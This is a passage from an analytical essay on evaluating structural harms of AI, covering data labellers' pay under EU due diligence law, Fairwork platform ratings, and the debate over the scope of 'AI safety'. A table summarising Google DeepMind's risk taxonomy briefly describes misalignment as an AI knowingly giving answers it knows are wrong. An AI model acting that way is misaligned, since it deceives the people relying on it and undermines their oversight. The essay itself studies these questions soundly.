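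The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 made due diligence a legal duty for large companies. Unlike the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, the directive directly covers working conditions. Its list of protected rights includes a living wage for employees, an adequate living income for self-employed workers, and safe and healthy conditions. It applies to suppliers involved in developing a product or service, which plausibly includes data labelling, and it also covers workers outside the EU. This partly settles the first step of the labelling example, because the law already counts low pay as a harm.

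Under the directive, a company may also have to change its own purchasing practices, since these may contribute to the problem. The developer in the example could, for instance, have to extend the deadline when it doubles an order. A code of conduct that does not change the price would put the whole burden on the contractor.

In early 2026 the EU narrowed the directive. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. Google and Meta are well above these thresholds, but a smaller AI developer could be exempt however many labellers it relied on. Companies must comply from July 2029, and national authorities will be able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The amendments removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so whether injured workers can sue will depend more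 on national law.

Companies may also ask suppliers with fewer than 5,000 employees only for information they cannot reasonably get another way. This protects small firms from excessive questionnaires. The rule shouldn't prevent a developer from asking about labellers' pay and hours, which it can hardly learn elsewhere, but a developer that prefers not to know may use it as an excuse not to ask.

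Nobody yet knows how well the directive works for AI. A company might report as selectively as Meta did under the Digital Services Act, for instance by stating how many suppliers have signed a code of conduct but not what those suppliers pay their workers.

### Scoring the platforms from outside

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, assesses companies that organise work through digital platforms. It scores each company out of ten, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. The first point in each category is for meeting a basic standard, and the second is for meeting a more demanding one. Fairwork awards a point only if it has evidence that the company meets the standard, and it draws on public documents, workers' accounts and information from the company's managers.

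The platform bears the burden of proof, so secrecy lowers its score. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, an employer that publishes no audit may look exempt. But a platform's low score can mean either bad conditions or missing evidence.

Pay is the hardest item to judge for online work. Suppose a platform pays $6 an hour for tasks in a place where the minimum wage is $5. If workers also spend 20 minutes looking for tasks for every paid hour, as the International Labour Organization's survey found, they earn $4.50 an hour. An assessor who looked only at the advertised rate would pass the platform. In Fairwork's 2025 ratings of online work platforms, most could not show that their workers earned at least the local minimum wage.

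Fairwork has no legal power and relies on publicity, which works best on a platform whose customers care about its reputation. A developer could buy only from contractors above a certain Fairwork score, so that contractors don't lose orders when they raise wages. Such a rule is practical because Fairwork applies the same standards to every platform.

### Access, cost and power to compel change

The methods differ most in what an assessor needs and what happens if the company ignores the result.

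| Method | Access | Main cost | Who assesses | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | People and documents that explain how the work is organised | Days for the analysis, often months for gaining access | Engineers or researchers, usually with the company's help | None |
| Institutional logics | Public documents, and ideally internal ones | Mostly the analyst's time | Any trained researcher | None |
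| Field measurement | Users, records and a comparison group | Months or years of study | Researchers, with or without the company | None |
| Due diligence under EU law | Suppliers' records and workers | Staff at the company and its suppliers | The company, under a national authority | Orders and fines from 2029 |
| Fairwork | Workers and public documents, plus any evidence the platform offers | A research team for each round of ratings | Independent researchers | Publicity |

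Only the directive has legal force, but it leaves the assessment to the company. Fairwork is independent but can't require a company to hand over its payroll records. A national authority could combine legal force with independence by having independent researchers interview a sample of a developer's labellers and compare their accounts with the company's report. The authority would have to protect the workers' identities, because a contractor could decline to renew the contracts of workers it knew had complained.

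STPA would be most useful when the developer is drafting a labelling contract. The analysis takes little effort at that point, and the developer can still add a limit on daily quotas or a right to inspect pay records. The directive also obliges companies to consult workers and their representatives, including those at suppliers. If companies consult them before the analyst finalizes the list of losses, workers can add trauma and low pay to it themselves.

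## The dispute over whether safety evaluations should cover structural harm

Researchers disagree about whether structural harm belongs to AI safety. Some want safety assessments to stay limited to injuries to people, property and the environment. Others accept that structural risks matter but would leave them to other institutions, while a third group wants safety to cover every harm that AI causes. Some critics argue that evaluation, or the language of safety, adds to the harm. The outcome matters in practice because the boundaries of a field influence which research gets funded and which experts governments consult.

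### Keeping safety narrow

Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and power stations usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines a harm's likelihood and severity. Engineers have traditionally counted harms to health, including severe psychological injury such as trauma, and harms to property and the environment.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, use this definition as a baseline to trace how the meaning of safety has changed. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed in 2016 that the meanings of words for harm tend to broaden over time. "Bullying" once meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. People later applied it to single or unintended acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep because the threshold for using the word drops. They also applied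 it to adults at work, which he calls horizontal creep because the word covers a new kind of case.

In AI, Fearnley and Habli find vertical creep where assessors count emotional wellbeing as well as trauma. They find horizontal creep where safety also covers systemic injustice and existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. For example, a discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms that bear on whether AI is safe. By this baseline, a laboratory that tests for loss of control is also using "safety" in an expanded sense.

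Fearnley and Habli think a wider meaning of safety encourages people to examine how different risks interact, and pushes developers to state which harms they mean. They don't call for a return to the old meaning. The drawbacks they describe are overload, vagueness and quarrels within the field. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the summit's declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared this to making the American workplace safety agency responsible for preventing discrimination and retaining laid-off workers.

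In another paper, *Risk of What?*, however, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) propose adding psychological harm to the traditional list but leaving out systemic harm, because it presents "intractable practical challenges" for current safety methods. An assessor who followed this proposal could check whether Instagram's night-time notifications damage teenagers' mental health, but would not examine the advertising business that gives Meta a reason to send them.

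The practical objection is serious. An engineer can set a limit on how often a brake may fail, but nobody has agreed how much power a search engine may have over shoe shops. Without a limit, an assessor can't say whether the search engine passes. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask whether safety engineers can realistically take on moral, social and economic harms. Perhaps they can't, but a company could hire an economist to use other methods. The hospital audit and the browser experiments on Google Search measured effects of this kind with ordinary statistics.

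Safety engineering also supports the narrow view less than its traditional list of harms suggests. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on Nancy Leveson's work to criticise the first full International AI Safety Report, which defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people, rules and organisations around the software. A reliable component is not enough to make a system safe, and is not always necessary. Accurate face recognition can help someone persecute a minority, while a weather model can be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots have current measurements and know how to respond.

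Dobbe and Fearnley both start from safety engineering but largely answer different questions, though their conclusions appear opposite. Dobbe is mainly concerned with how much of a system's surroundings to examine, and Fearnley with which harms to count. The answers to these two questions can combine in four ways.

| Harms that count | Examine only the model | Also examine the people and organisations around it |
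|---|---|---|
| Injury to health, property or the environment | Whether the model helps someone make a weapon | Whether labelling violent text traumatises workers |
| Any serious harm | Whether the model's answers stereotype a group | Whether labellers earn a living wage |

The trauma that moderators in Nairobi describe would count as harm even under the traditional definition, so a developer could start assessing it without settling the argument about concept creep. Assessing low pay, however, requires expanding the list of harms.

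Albergotti's comparison also omits that the workplace safety agency can ignore discrimination because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission deals with it. A narrow definition of AI safety does little damage if somebody else is responsible for the harms it excludes.

### Leaving structural risks to other institutions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, sorts risks by the kind of response that would help.

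| Risk | What happens | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm, for example by attacking critical infrastructure | Main focus |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving answers it knows are wrong | Main focus |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that needs maintenance | Left to standard safety engineering |
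| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Out of scope |

In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues define a structural harm as one that correcting a single person or AI system would not have been enough to prevent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave a similar account in 2019, and Allan Dafoe is also an author of the DeepMind paper, so the company did not overlook the subject. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside because there are so many and each often needs its own remedy. They add that a developer can seldom provide that remedy, since it often requires new norms or institutions. Their technical work may still help, because if developers know how to train models towards any chosen target, governments can set requirements for models that are hard to define exactly.

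There is a good case for dividing the work this way. A competition authority can demand a company's records, and few people would trust Google DeepMind to judge Google's market power.

But the division works only if someone has both the duty to investigate and the data to do so. The European Commission has the duty to investigate search rankings and can obtain Google's data. In New York, employers must publish audits of hiring software, but vendors hold most of the useful records. In data labour, a contractor has the payslips and the developer sets the price, but the EU's due diligence rules don't apply until 2029. If several similar chatbots together make people worse at thinking for themselves, each developer can study its own users, but no authority is clearly responsible for combining the results.

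Shah and colleagues' reason for leaving out structural risks also applies to some of those risks better than to others. A laboratory can't end an arms race between states by itself, but it can write a minimum wage into its labelling contracts, as OpenAI could have done with Sama. The plan would leave out low pay anyway, because it covers only harms severe enough to "significantly harm humanity". That limit is reasonable for a technical research plan, but it means someone else at the company has to oversee the contracts.

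### Widening safety to every harm from AI

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They reject the narrower views that it concerns only catastrophes from future systems and that it includes only work that uses engineering methods. They write that a safety evaluation might assess harm to the workers who process a model's training data.

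Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, in part, that ethics and safety problems can have the same cause. A language model can produce hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because it learned from text that contained both. Researchers who study one problem can therefore learn from those who study the other, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini want laboratories to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

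Harding and Kirk-Giannini also compare three imaginary research communities. One chooses projects purely by how much harm they should prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. They conclude that the first, unrestricted community would prevent the most harm, but defining it as the one that chooses projects on their merits nearly guarantees that result. Real funders don't know in advance which projects will work, and some may do better by specialising in a subject they understand. In response to a related worry, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it, though they suspect that it doesn't deserve more than other work.

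Even their definition may miss domination, which Young included in structural injustice. They concede that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. A website owner's objection to depending on Google, for example, might fall outside the field.

Other researchers argue that AI safety should also cover AI's effects on work. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) holds that safety "cannot be divorced from labor market dynamics and economic justice". It suggests that the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of people's agency and economic dignity at work, and also lists unequal access to AI resources as a concern. Ranking this risk above the others would require evidence on the size of each.

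Honesty is another argument for covering structural harm. A company that calls its chatbot safe invites the public to trust it, and customers may feel misled when they learn how the company treated its labellers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a similar worry about "safety-washing", in which developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. How far the word "safe" misleads people depends on what they think it means. Parents who buy a toy with a safety label probably expect that it won't choke a child, and don't take the label as a guarantee of good wages at the factory. A survey could establish whether people understand "safe AI" more broadly than that. In the meantime, developers could list in each system card the harms they did not assess.

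### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that whether a model is safe usually depends on where and how people use it. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, can look like an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which the model never sees. To guarantee that it never helps with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites are therefore a better defence.

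Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse. They think their argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias, and they allow exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, is closer to their position than the two titles suggest. It argues that some protections belong in the model, and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it.

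Their main argument only indirectly supports assessing structural harm. It shows that evaluators need to look beyond the model, but an evaluator could do that and still ignore wages and market power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about incentives is more useful here. A developer benefits from finding a fault that more training can fix, but would rather not find a harm that it can't fix in the model, because it would then have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something dangerous. They want tests for such harms to be led by outsiders with better incentives. A developer has much the same reason not to ask for a contractor's payslips.

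### Benchmarks as a source of injustice

All these proposals assume that better evaluation would help. Branford and Kraft argue that evaluation, as AI researchers now practise it, does harm of its own. Young described five "faces of oppression", and they find four of them in the use of benchmarks:

- exploitation, because many researchers work to raise scores that large companies are best placed to profit from;
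- marginalisation, because researchers without enough computing power cannot compete;
- powerlessness, because most researchers and users have no say in the standards that govern them;
- cultural imperialism, because the tests present one culture's judgements as universal.

Benchmarks also depend on people who write and label the test cases, often for low and unstable pay. An evaluator studying structural harm could therefore rely on badly paid labellers.

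There is good evidence that many benchmarks are poor measures. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half either did not define what they were measuring or used a contested definition, and slightly under half came with no evidence that they measured it. Another study found that several of 20 question-answering benchmarks contained too many questions about men and Western places.

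Some AI companies also have documented conflicts of interest over benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in late 2024. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which created the test, kept their partnership secret until the o3 announcement. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train the model on the problems. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has said the company's benchmark results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit".

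The claim that benchmarks cause power to concentrate is much less certain. The largest companies have more chips, data and money, and would probably dominate the field even without published rankings. Branford and Kraft argue, plausibly, that a high ranking adds to this advantage by bringing prestige and trust. But knowing that rich institutions create the most popular benchmarks doesn't show how the field would look without those benchmarks. Branford and Kraft also acknowledge that they are assuming economic and political motives behind exaggerated claims about results. Researchers could test whether benchmarks have this effect by tracking what laboratories spend on a neglected language before and after a prominent ranking adds it.

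The argument about labour has a similar gap. The cited studies describe precarious conditions in data work, but conditions vary. For example, expert mathematicians wrote the problems for FrontierMath. An evaluator can also avoid this harm by paying people properly.

Branford and Kraft's criticism applies mainly to standard tests and public rankings. It applies less to the hospital audit or a wage survey, because neither produces a ranking that anyone could gain prestige by topping. They want assessments of particular uses, repeated over time, and want regulators to provide places where affected people can dispute the results. They also repeat a warning that companies can run websites where the public votes on chatbots' answers, and use the votes as free labour while presenting the exercise as democratic.

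### The language of safety

In November 2023, shortly after the AI Safety Summit, Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society objected to putting all of AI's harms under the heading of "safety". Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, argues that politicians who do this may turn questions about power into administrative tasks such as standards, reports and audits. Campaigners could then demand that a company audit its surveillance, but would find it harder to ask whether the company should collect the data at all.

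Chen's evidence comes from *The First Civil Right*, a history of American prisons by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from lawless violence by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this emphasis on lawless violence made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers came to focus on modernising the police and making procedures fair, and prisons later grew enormously.

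If Murakawa is right, the language of safety can have this effect. Chen extends the argument from policing to AI by analogy, and mostly presents it as a risk. New York's hiring law fits the prediction well, since an employer can publish a terrible ratio and keep using the tool. The European Commission's case against TikTok doesn't fit. It relies on a duty to assess and reduce risks, yet the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, which would affect how the company makes money. The enforcement powers in a law probably matter more than whether it uses the word "safety". Researchers could check this by comparing bills that lawmakers presented as safety measures with bills on the same harm that they presented as workers' rights.

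### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have also argued that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this claim into two steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and these distract people from present harms. The paper questions both steps. For example, ChatGPT's success may have brought in the investment, which then led to more worry about extinction.

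In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

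The table gives the difference that the headlines about catastrophe made, compared with reading none.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
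| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of hypotheses.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is no consistent sign that they made people less concerned about immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

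This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, but participants read only five headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mainly ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results provide little evidence about concern for data labellers or businesses that depend on a platform.

The experiments also measured the attitudes of the public, who don't have to choose between the two concerns. A foundation has a fixed budget and a parliament has limited time, so one concern can displace the other even if every voter cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

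Evidence on whether warnings about extinction have drawn funding and regulatory attention away from structural harms is scattered. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, after the warnings had become prominent. This is only one funder, and the second grant might have been larger without the warnings. In regulation, the EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess loss of control but lets signatories conclude that concentration of power is not a systemic risk under the AI Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk explains this difference at least as well as distraction does. To find out whether one concern displaced the other, researchers would need records of the applications that funders rejected and of how regulators divided their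 staff's time before and after 2023.
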